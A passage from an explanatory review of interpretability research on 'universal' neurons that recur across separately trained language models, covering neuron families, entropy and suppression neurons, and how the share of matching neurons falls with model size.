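The smaller figure is weak evidence that the models share neurons, because most neurons have no close match anywhere, so their four correlations are all fairly low and have little room to differ. The figure for universal neurons is stronger evidence. If their matches were due to luck, a high correlation in one model would often come with a low one in another, and the gap would be far wider than 0.105. Training seems to produce much the same core of neurons in all five models.

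Counterparts also tend to lie at a similar depth. Gurnee and colleagues searched every layer of the other models for the best match to each neuron in the reference model. For each reference layer, they then calculated what share of the best matches fell in each layer of the other models. The matches were concentrated in layers at about the same depth. If depth made no difference, each of the 24 layers in GPT2-medium would contain about 4% of them.

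Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that neurons specialise in computations that belong to a particular stage of the network. However, the pattern covers all neurons, and the great majority have no close match. Layers at the same depth probably hold similar information, so a neuron's best match would tend to be there even if the two neurons were only loosely related. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the models process text in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they use the same neurons to do so. It also means that researchers studying larger models could save computation by comparing only layers at similar depths.

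### Universal neurons during training

To see when shared neurons appear, Nandan and colleagues compared five GPT2-small models with different seeds at five checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They measured correlations over 5 million tokens.

Universal neurons were present well before training ended. Three-quarters of the way through, Nandan and colleagues found that 5.71% of neurons were universal, not far from the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for the same design. This partly replicates Gurnee and colleagues' result, though Nandan and colleagues used a twentieth as much text and set a threshold for each pair of models.

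More than 80% of universal neurons also stayed universal from one checkpoint to another, and they were most stable in the early and deep layers. If the universal neurons were chosen at random at each checkpoint, only about 6% would persist.

Persistence within a run is easier to explain than recurrence across runs. Each checkpoint starts from the previous one's weights, and a neuron whose weights change little keeps responding to the same inputs. High persistence shows that the matches are not short-lived coincidences, but it does not explain why separate runs arrive at the same neurons.

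Nandan and colleagues also ablated universal neurons, removing their contribution, and measured the effect on cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it is low when the model predicts well. Ablating universal neurons had a significant effect on the loss, so the models do use these neurons.

To test whether the models depend on universal neurons more than on others, one could compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing the same number of other neurons from the same layer. The comparison neurons would also need weights of similar size, to separate the effect of universality from that of weight size. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically have larger weights than others in their layer, and removing a neuron with large output weights tends to disturb the residual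 stream more.

### What a share of 1 to 5% implies

At least 95% of the neurons in these models do not recur, even though only the seed differed. A neuron-by-neuron description of one model would therefore mostly not apply to another model of the same design. This counts heavily against the strongest version of the universality hypothesis, that networks share individual neurons. If all networks learned the same features and gave each feature its own neuron, nearly every neuron would recur.

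More than a thousand neurons in GPT2-medium have excess correlations above 0.5, whereas these correlations would be close to zero if neurons were arbitrary directions in a layer. Something in the data or the training process leads different seeds to produce single neurons with the same function, and Gurnee and colleagues found that these functions usually have a clear interpretation.

Between these extremes, the share of neurons that recur is a poor measure of how much two networks have in common. The universality hypothesis is about features and circuits, and networks that have most of their features in common but store them in superposition could have as few matching neurons as networks that have very few features in common.

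The share also counts every neuron equally, whether it fires on one rare word or influences nearly every prediction, so 1% of the neurons could account for much more or much less than 1% of the neurons' total effect on the model's predictions.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret their result as further evidence that "individual neurons are not the appropriate unit of analysis" for most of what networks do. This is plausible, but it assumes that the right units would recur across networks. A neuron can have a clear function in its own network without having a counterpart in another. The first-layer neurons that Li and colleagues could predict only from several neurons in the other network may be examples, since a single neuron in one network can perform a function that a few neurons share in the other.

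The behavior of the other neurons better supports their interpretation. Before the nonlinearity, the totals of a typical non-universal neuron roughly follow a bell curve, as would be expected if the neuron adds up many unrelated influences. A neuron that detected one uncommon feature would instead have a low total most of the time and occasionally a very high one, as universal neurons do. So most neurons both lack a counterpart and show independent signs of not representing any one thing.

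## What do the recurring neurons respond to, and what do they do?

Universal neurons fire in an unusual pattern. Many respond to something a person can name, such as medical text or a particular word. Others are easier to understand from their output weights, which show how they change the model's predictions.

### How universal neurons differ statistically

Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons in GPT2-small, GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M typically have large weights and a large negative input bias ($b_j$ in the formula for a neuron's activation) compared with other neurons in the same layers. The bias keeps the input to the GELU below zero on most tokens, so the GELU outputs almost nothing and the neuron fires only when the neuron's input closely matches its input weights.

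The large weights suggest that these neurons are useful. Training included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so weights tend to stay large only if they improve predictions enough to offset the penalty.

Skew and kurtosis describe how a neuron's totals are distributed. If $z$ is the total before the nonlinearity, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}.$$

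The totals of universal neurons have very high skew and kurtosis. Skew is positive when there is a long tail of high values, and kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for much of the variance. The totals of non-universal neurons roughly follow a bell curve, which has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. For comparison, a total that takes one value on 99% of tokens and a higher value on the other 1% has a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98.

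A monosemantic neuron for an uncommon feature would behave this way, but so would some polysemantic neurons. A neuron that fired on two unrelated features, each present on 0.5% of tokens, would have the same skew and kurtosis as one that fired on a single feature present on 1%. Universality is measured by correlation, which a few large activations can dominate, so the measure may also explain part of the pattern. Dravid and colleagues point out that monosemanticity has no agreed operational definition and treat their own measures of it as proxies.

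Almost all of the neurons that fire on most tokens have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they remove from the residual stream roughly the pattern that makes them fire. Gurnee and colleagues do not fully understand why this relationship is so strong. These neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlations.

### Testing what a neuron responds to

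Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to classify them. Each test checks whether each token has a particular property, such as containing a digit or being all in capitals. For grammatical properties, they used labels from spaCy, a program that identifies parts of speech and the roles of words in a sentence.

The score for a test is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the answer accounts for. Let $v$ be the activation, $y$ the answer (1 for yes and 0 for no) and $\beta$ the fraction of tokens for which it is yes. The score is

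$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

The numerator is the variance within the two groups of tokens. If the question separates the tokens on which the neuron fires from those on which it doesn't, this variance is small and the score is close to 1. For a yes-or-no question, the score equals the squared correlation between the activation and the answer.

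Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron fires on commas, which make up 2% of tokens. Its activation has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 on commas, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.05 on all other tokens. The total variance is 0.559, of which 0.069 remains within the two groups, so the test "Is this a comma?" scores 0.88, the fraction of the variance it explains. The score would be 0.43 if the test identified only half of the commas, and 0.16 if it identified all of them but also included other punctuation that makes up 8% of tokens.

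The test can only find properties the researchers thought to include. Like the correlation between two neurons, it gives little weight to rare inputs.

### Families of neurons

The tests and the manual inspection led to a small number of families. Layers are numbered from zero here.

| Family | Example of what a neuron fires on | Usual depth |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | The token "an" | First two layers |
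| Alphabet | One letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | As for single-token neurons, of which they are a subclass |
| Previous-token | Any token that follows a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Tokens at particular distances from the start of the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or a verb form | Spread through the network |
| Semantic | Medical text, or places in Canada | None reported |

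Single-token neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues call unigram neurons, are the most common family. One word can correspond to several tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized or has a space before it, and one token can appear in very different words. For example, the token "an" can be a whole word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "gigantism", and some of the neurons that fire on "an" respond differently in these three cases. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suggest that the early neurons extend the embedding, which already represents the current token, with details that it has no room for.

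Universal alphabet neurons exist for 18 of the 26 English letters.

The researchers found the previous-token family by accident. After noticing the neuron that fires after commas, they repeated their single-token tests with every label shifted by one position and found many more such neurons. These neurons depend on earlier attention layers for information about the previous token, which may be why they are typically a few layers deeper than single-token neurons.

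For position neurons, Gurnee and colleagues borrowed a method from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), a study of the OPT family of models. That study had come across neurons that never fired except at the first few positions, whatever the text. To look for others, its authors measured the mutual information between whether a neuron fires, $a$, and the position, $t$:

$$I = \sum_{a}\sum_{t} p(a,t)\,\log\frac{p(a,t)}{p(a)\,p(t)}.$$

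This measure is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position, and it rises as firing depends more on position. The count includes neurons with a value above 0.05. GPT-2 already adds a learned vector for each position at the start of the network, so it's unclear why it needs neurons for the same purpose.

Semantic neurons respond to a topic or a kind of text. Three of them fire most strongly on places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, and many others fire on any text that isn't in English. Yes-or-no tests suit such neurons poorly. Gurnee and colleagues used labels for the source of each document, along with topics that a topic model generated and they named by hand. They expect that many interpretable neurons remain uncategorised.

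The researchers first selected neurons with high excess correlation, then chose examples whose function they could recognise. The examples therefore show that some universal neurons have clear functions, but not how much more interpretable universal neurons are than others. Measuring that would require people to judge random samples of both without knowing which was which. Dravid and colleagues made a small, similar comparison of randomly chosen recurring and non-recurring neurons from the same layers of Pythia-6.9B. The recurring neurons looked more coherent, but they do not treat this sample as evidence by itself.

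### What happens when universal neurons are removed

Besides the effect on the loss, Nandan and colleagues measured how much GPT2-small's predicted probabilities changed when they removed its universal neurons. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, whereas removing all the other neurons instead barely changed them.

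Taken literally, the second result means GPT2-small could lose about 94% of its feed-forward neurons with little harm. This would be remarkable, and it needs an independent check before anyone relies heavily on it. Dravid and colleagues also found that performance dropped sharply when they removed recurring neurons, which supports the less surprising half of the result.

Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This makes sense if many of them extend the embedding, because every later layer depends on that information. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that removing the entire first layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models ruins their predictions, while removing a middle layer does little damage.

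### Neurons that raise or lower the scores of particular tokens

In later layers, a neuron's output weights often reveal more about it than the tokens on which it fires. The unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token, called logits. Multiplying $W_U$ by a neuron's output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ gives one number for each vocabulary token, approximately how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit per unit of activation. This approximation leaves out any effect that passes through later layers.

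Gurnee and colleagues found three common patterns. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a related set of tokens and leave most others almost unchanged. One raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a related set, such as opening parentheses. Partition neurons divide the whole vocabulary in two, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the logits of those that do not.

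Skew and kurtosis can identify these patterns automatically when computed over the vocabulary instead of over the tokens in a text. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis because they strongly affect only a few tokens. The skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons. Partition neurons have high variance. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT2-medium fit one of these patterns.

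The patterns also appear at similar depths in all five seeds of GPT2-medium. From about halfway through the network, prediction neurons become steadily more common, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the end. This pattern might have arisen because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the results were largely the same.

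*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* extends the count to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons peak about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons are densest in the last layers. In the Phi models, prediction neurons make up nearly 15% of some layers and suppression neurons 25%, several times the peak shares in the other two families. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies the same classification to models that run a block of layers repeatedly. In most of them, these neurons are in the final layers, which run only once, though one model, Ouro, also has them in the repeated block.

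These counts can show similarities between models that neuron matching misses. Two models can have similar numbers of suppression neurons in their last layers even if few of those neurons have a close counterpart in the other model. The depth pattern is therefore better evidence that networks distribute functions across layers in the same way than that they share individual neurons.

Neurons that suppress years fire far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and so keep the prediction from becoming too confident. Several prediction and suppression neurons often affect the same set of tokens, and their combined effect may give a better estimate than any of them could alone.

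Most recent models complicate this analysis, because they use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. In the common SwiGLU design, the activation is

$$a = \text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}} \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

where Swish, like the GELU, keeps large positive values and sends large negative ones almost to zero. In GPT-2, an activation can never fall much below zero, so the output weights determine whether a neuron raises or lowers a token. In a gated neuron, the second factor can be strongly negative, and then the neuron subtracts its output weights instead of adding them. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out, the same neuron can therefore do either, depending on the context. A count of prediction and suppression neurons based only on output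 weights is less reliable in these models.

Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of each neuron's input and output weights in 12 gated models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to add more of what they detect, while in later layers they tend more to remove it. This resembles the shift from prediction to suppression, although it describes how a neuron's input and output weights relate, not how the neuron affects particular tokens.

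### Neurons that switch off attention heads

An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which gathers information from earlier positions. At each position, a head gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1, then outputs a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. A head therefore can't give every token zero weight.

Heads often put most of their attention on the special token that begins the sequence. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found that this token received at least 30% of the attention in 55.3% of the heads in an original GPT-2 model. No text comes before it, so it contributes the same vector whatever text follows. In the median head of the GPT2-medium model that Gurnee and colleagues examined, this vector is about a nineteenth as long as the average for other tokens. Attending to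 the first token therefore makes the head's output small.

Suppose an attention head gives scores of 0 to the first token, 1 to token A and 0 to token B. The softmax function, which raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, turns these into weights of about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If the first token's score rises to 4, the weights become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A still has 2.7 times as much weight as B, but together they contribute about a twelfth of what they did before.

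Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that cause such a change. A head compares a query, which it computes from the current position with a matrix $W_Q$, with a key for each earlier token. If $\mathbf{k}_{\text{first}}$ is the key of the first token, then

$$h = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \cdot W_Q^{\top}\mathbf{k}_{\text{first}}$$

estimates how much a neuron raises that token's score, with $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ scaled to length 1. A positive value means that the neuron tends to turn the head off, and a negative value means that it tends to turn it on.

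"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" tests a neuron in layer 4 that has a high value for a head in layer 5. Removing the neuron's contribution from the input of that head alone made the head pay less attention to the first token and increased the head's output. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism in GPT2-medium. The paper gives five more examples of neurons that turn heads on or off, but it does not show that a matched neuron in another seed controls a corresponding head.

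### Entropy neurons

Weight decay penalizes large weights, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons with the largest weights. Most of these fire on the token that begins a sequence. The neuron with the 15th-largest weights in GPT2-medium is in the last layer, so it can only affect the logits, but its output weights have almost no direct effect on them.

The explanation involves layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which is proportional to the vector's length after the mean is subtracted. Adding a component that lengthens this vector therefore shrinks its other components after the division.

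If three possible next tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, the softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Suppose the neuron then adds a vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores, at right angles to the existing vector and 1.73 times as long. By Pythagoras, the total length doubles, because $1 + 1.73^2$ is about 4. LayerNorm then divides by twice as much, which halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are now about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is unchanged, but the prediction is less confident. Its entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

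This kind of caution raises the loss ($-\log p$) slightly when the model is right, from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token is correct. It lowers the loss much more when the model is wrong, from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third token is correct.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea by fixing the neuron at increasingly high activations and comparing it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The LayerNorm divisor and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Another neuron, whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction, lowered the entropy. GPT2-small has a similar pair with an even stronger effect. Because these experiments forced the neurons to chosen values, they do not establish that the model uses them this way on ordinary text. In some cases, a higher activation lowered the entropy.

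In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons on ordinary text and in more models. They first showed that the unembedding maps about a dozen directions in GPT2-small's 768-dimensional residual stream to almost zero. The output weights of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely within these directions.

They then measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in loss, the total effect. They repeated this while holding the LayerNorm divisor at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. The share that passes through LayerNorm is

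$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

For randomly chosen neurons in GPT2-small, the total and direct effects were about the same. For entropy neurons, the share was about 80% in GPT2-small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. The mechanism exists in several model families but is much weaker in some. Dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero during training, may be one reason for the difference. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more clearly ignored set of directions than one trained without it.

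Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons by their weights and effects, not by matching activations between models. Their result shows that neurons with the same role recur across model families, but it doesn't show that their activations would correlate from one model to another.

One entropy neuron in GPT2-small is especially active when a passage repeats. Attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next, which makes the model very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first occurrence, the entropy of the model's predictions on the repeat fell by up to 70%. Interfering with the induction heads reduced the neuron's activation, so the heads partly control it.

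The same study describes token frequency neurons, which adjust confidence differently, by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its overall frequency in the training text. This moves the prediction towards or away from those frequencies.

Baroni and colleagues tested the role of LayerNorm more directly by removing it. They replaced its changing divisor with a fixed number, one layer at a time, and retrained GPT-2 briefly after each step. Replacing the activation of any of three entropy neurons with its average increased the loss in the original GPT2-medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version also made more confident predictions, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues acknowledge that losing the entropy neurons' effect probably doesn't explain all of this difference, because the rest of the network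 also had to adapt.

The output ignores certain directions only approximately. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) examined the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. A change along these directions moved the logits less than a random change of the same length, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. This is because the leading candidates for the next token differ along these directions, although the vocabulary as a whole varies little. Xu held the LayerNorm divisor fixed, so this mechanism is separate from the one that entropy neurons use. A neuron that writes to these directions could therefore change which token the model ranks highest, as well as the model's confidence.

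Recent work also suggests a wider role. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) finds that disabling entropy neurons changes whether a model relies on the text in its context or on facts learned in training, more than disabling random sets of neurons does. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds sparse autoencoder features that lie in the weakly amplified directions, including an opposed pair whose combined activity closely follows the entropy. Some other features in these directions have a negligible effect on the entropy.

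### Why there are near-duplicates

Near-duplicates within a model are particularly common among single-token neurons. They look wasteful, because one neuron with larger output weights could apparently replace two. Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible explanations for the duplication.

Weight decay might favour spreading a function over several neurons, but the advantage is probably small. A neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 2 has a penalty of $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Two neurons with input and output weights of length 1 have the same combined effect and a total penalty of 4. With a ReLU, a single neuron can achieve the same effect and penalty if its input and output weights each have length 1.41. The GELU behaves much like a ReLU for large total inputs, so a similar rescaling should nearly work there too.

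Dropout could also encourage copies of a neuron, because a model that relies on a single neuron does worse when training sets that neuron to zero, but in these GPT-2 models dropout acts on the output of the feed-forward layer, not on individual neurons. GPT2-small also has more redundant weights than GPT2-medium even though both used the same dropout rate, so dropout can't explain that difference.

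A third possibility is that some copies are leftovers that were useful earlier in training. Removing the copies one at a time, and then all together, would help show whether the model still uses them.

The two remaining explanations are consistent with the copies having different weights. The copies may differ on rarer features, or they may form an ensemble of estimates with independent errors. Averaging four such estimates, if equally good, would cut the error variance to a quarter. The neurons that respond differently to "an" as a word and as part of a word are direct evidence that at least some copies have different functions.

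*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* offers some evidence for ensembles. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from neuron activations in GPT-2 XL whether the next token would be "ing". The probes were trained on 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons, separately and in groups. Groups did better than any single neuron, and the best groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model's own top prediction. However, groups would also do better if each neuron detected a different clue to the same ending. Examining the tokens on which near-duplicates disagree could distinguish the two cases. The disagreements should look random if the neurons form an ensemble, but should occur on recognisable kinds of text if the neurons have different secondary features.

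## Do larger models share more neurons or fewer?

Gurnee and colleagues counted universal neurons in only three small models and left open how recurrence depends on scale. They suggested that larger models might have fewer universal neurons. Earlier work had found that fewer neurons in larger models had good plain-language explanations, and universal neurons tend to be ones people can explain. Testing this would have required larger models trained from several seeds.

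Dravid and colleagues studied much larger models and found that as model size increases, the number of recurring neurons rises but their share of all neurons falls.

### Counting matches in models of up to 30 billion parameters

Dravid and colleagues used four families of language models: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5. All were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. For each comparison, they took two models of about the same size from different families and ran both on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. They then counted the Rosetta neurons, pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match. The smallest models had about 100 million parameters and the largest about 30 billion.

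The counts followed a power law,

$$R = cN^{a},$$

where $R$ is the number of Rosetta neurons and $N$ is the average number of neurons in the two models. The constant $c$ depends on the families compared. The exponent $a$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. An exponent of 1 would mean that the share stays constant, and an exponent below 1 means that it falls.

The models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. With $a = 0.6$, the number of Rosetta neurons rises by a factor of $50^{0.6}$, or about 10.5, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of its original value (10.5/50). An exponent of 0.5 would reduce the share to about 14% of that value, and 0.7 to about 31%.

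The pattern was similar in vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. Dravid and colleagues used 50,000 generated pictures to match neurons in image generators with neurons in networks that analyse images, and again found exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7. The law also held when they counted only neurons with a match in each of two other families.

These power laws fit the counts with $R^2$ values around 0.99, but some of the curves have few points. The comparison of Pythia with GPT-2 has only three, and a curve with two adjustable parameters will often pass close to three rising points. The comparisons of Pythia with OPT (six points) and OPT with Qwen-2.5 (five points) are better evidence.

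Size again seems to explain only part of the difference that Gurnee and colleagues found between their GPT-2 models. GPT2-medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT2-small, so the law's exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would reduce the share of universal neurons by 25 to 39%. The share actually fell by about 70%, although the two studies use different measures.

### Is size the cause?

Models from different families differ in architecture and training data, and larger models within a family have often seen more text. To isolate the effect of size, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed. All the models used the same training recipe and had seen the same amount of text. The shares in this table are calculated from the counts.

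| Pythia model | Neurons | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The exponent here is about 0.68, within the range found across families. This is good evidence that size itself reduces the share, at least up to 410 million parameters. For larger models, the only evidence comes from comparisons between families.

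Model family may matter less than one would expect. Pythia-160M shares 3,156 Rosetta neurons with another seed of itself and 2,672 with the smallest GPT-2 model, only about 15% fewer, even though GPT-2 belongs to a different family and was trained on different text.

The relationship with size takes time to develop. After 1,000 training steps, the two 410M models had 9,770 matches, nearly twice as many as at the end of training, and the exponent across the five sizes was 1.11. By 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens, the exponent had settled at 0.69, and the counts hardly changed after that. Dravid and colleagues do not explain the early peak. Many neurons in both models may at first follow simple patterns, such as which tokens are common.

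A larger network also has more candidates for each match, which could inflate the count. To test this, Dravid and colleagues applied the same procedure to untrained networks with random weights and found few matches and no systematic increase with size. They found the same in trained networks when they shuffled one model's text positions.

These tests rule out chance matches, but not matches between neurons that merely carry similar mixtures of information. Repeating the count at each model size with Gurnee and colleagues' rotated baseline would show how much of the growth comes from neurons that match better than arbitrary directions do.

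DINOv3, a family of vision models, is one clear exception to the law. Its number of matches did not rise steadily with model size, although it did in the previous version, DINOv2. DINOv3's training adds a constraint that keeps some internal statistics close to their values from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how neurons organise features. If so, the number of matches depends on how a model is trained as well as on its size.

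### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent by treating training as dividing a limited budget among features. Their model assumes that networks are in superposition, with more features than neurons. A feature with a neuron nearly to itself should be easier to match in another network than one that shares neurons.

Let $r$ be the rank of a feature, with $r = 1$ for the most important. Importance means how much the feature helps to reduce the loss, and the model assumes that it falls as a power of rank:

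$$w_r = Cr^{-b}, \qquad b > 1.$$

If $b = 2$, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

Next, let $s_r$ be the variance that feature $r$ contributes to the neuron that best isolates it, divided by that neuron's variance from everything else. If $s_r$ is 0, no neuron isolates the feature, though the network may still represent it across many neurons. The ratio also determines how strongly matched neurons correlate. If it is 3 in both networks, the correlation is 0.75.

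The benefit of isolating a feature is $w_r \log(1+s_r)$. The logarithm comes from treating the neuron as a noisy measurement of the feature. If the feature and noise are normally distributed and the feature has variance 1, reading the neuron reduces the uncertainty about the feature to $1/(1+s_r)$. Raising $s_r$ from 0 to 1 halves this uncertainty, but raising it from 9 to 10 only reduces it from 0.10 to 0.09, so making a clean neuron cleaner brings little benefit.

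The budget for isolation is proportional to the number of neurons. Normalisation keeps the average variance per neuron within a fixed limit, so the total variance can grow only in proportion to $N$. Each neuron also has some irreducible noise, which limits how much isolation a given amount of variance can provide. The best division of the budget is the solution to

$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

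where $\kappa$ is a constant.

At the best division, moving a little of the budget from one isolated feature to another gains nothing. A small increase in $s_r$ must therefore bring the same benefit for every feature that receives any of the budget:

$$\frac{Cr^{-b}}{1+s_r} = \lambda.$$

Beyond some cutoff rank $r_0$, a feature is too unimportant to isolate. At the cutoff itself $s_r$ is 0, so $\lambda = Cr_0^{-b}$. Substituting this gives

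$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{b} - 1 \quad \text{for } r \le r_0,$$

and $s_r = 0$ for every feature after that.

The remaining step is to find the cutoff. Replacing the sum in the budget with an integral gives

$$\kappa N = \int_1^{r_0}\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{b} - 1\right]dr = \frac{r_0^{\,b} - b\,r_0}{b-1} + 1.$$

When $r_0$ is large, the term $r_0^{\,b}$ outweighs the others, so $r_0$ grows in proportion to $N^{1/b}$.

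Finally, suppose that a feature produces a match only if $s_r$ is at least some threshold $\tau$ greater than 1. A feature with $s_r$ above 1 contributes more variance to its neuron than everything else combined, so no two such features can share a neuron. The last feature to meet the threshold has rank $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/b}$. The number of matches is therefore also proportional to $N^{1/b}$, and the exponent $a$ in the scaling law is $1/b$.

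With $b = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the budget equation reduces to $r_0 = 1 + \sqrt{N}$. A network with 10,000 neurons then has a cutoff at rank 101. If a match requires $s_r$ to be at least 3, only features up to half that rank produce matches, which is about 50 features. In a network with a million neurons, about 500 features produce matches. The larger network has 100 times as many neurons but only 10 times as many matches, because much of the additional budget goes to making the most important features cleaner.

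The threshold affects the number of matches at a given size but not the exponent. Similarly, when Dravid and colleagues relaxed the matching rule to accept neurons among each other's $k$ closest, the counts rose but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1.

### Which assumptions produce the exponent?

The falling share depends mainly on the assumption that $b$ is greater than 1. If $b$ were less than 1, the same derivation would make the cutoff proportional to $N$, and the share would stay constant. Dravid and colleagues assume $b > 1$ so that the total importance of all features is finite, and they cite other scaling theories that use similar power laws. If importance fell exponentially with rank instead of following a power law, the number of matches would grow only with the logarithm of $N$.

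The result depends just as much on the benefit being logarithmic. If the benefit of isolating a feature were instead the reduction in squared error, which is $s_r/(1+s_r)$ in the same noisy measurement, the exponent would be $2/b$ when $b$ is above 2, and the share would stay constant when $b$ is below 2. An observed exponent of 0.6 implies $b$ is about 1.7 with the logarithmic benefit, but about 3.3 with squared error.

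The exponent also depends on how fast the budget grows. If the budget grew as $N^p$ instead of $N$, the exponent would be $p/b$. The observed exponent therefore can't determine the importance curve, the benefit and the budget separately.

To connect isolated features with matching neurons, the model also assumes that separately trained networks rank features in roughly the same order and that the other activity in their neurons is unrelated. Both assumptions are plausible for networks trained on similar data, but they presuppose much of the recurrence the model is supposed to explain.

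Dravid and colleagues checked the mathematics by simulating pairs of networks with 1,024 to 131,072 neurons. They gave the simulated neurons the isolation scores that the model predicts, then applied their usual matching rule. The exponents were within about 0.05 of $1/b$. This supports using mutual best matches to count isolated features, but it doesn't show that real training divides capacity this way.

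The model may therefore explain a trend that the researchers had already measured. A stronger test would be to estimate $b$ from the training data and predict the exponent before counting any matches. The researchers could also train networks on data in which features become rare more quickly or more slowly, and see whether the exponent changes as predicted.

### Do shared neurons become more selective?

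The model also predicts that the average isolation of Rosetta neurons increases with $N$, because the total budget grows in proportion to $N$ while the number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly. With an exponent of 0.6, a 50-fold increase in $N$ would raise average isolation by a factor of about $50^{0.4}$, or 4.8. The other neurons should remain mixed, because most of the features they carry are not worth isolating. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the Neuron Polarization Effect.

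Nobody can measure isolation directly in a real network, because that would require knowing all of its features. The researchers used three indirect measures instead:

- **Output weights (language models).** Like Gurnee and colleagues, they calculated the kurtosis of each neuron's output weights over the vocabulary, which is high when a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. They reported it as excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.
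- **Neuron totals (both kinds of model).** They also calculated the excess kurtosis of each neuron's total before the nonlinearity.
- **Judgments by GPT-5.4 (vision models).** They showed the model the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with maps of where it fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all.

Rosetta neurons became more selective by all three measures as models grew. In Pythia, the average excess kurtosis of the other neurons' output weights stayed near zero. In the vision models, the share of other neurons that GPT-5.4 classified as monosemantic fell with model size.

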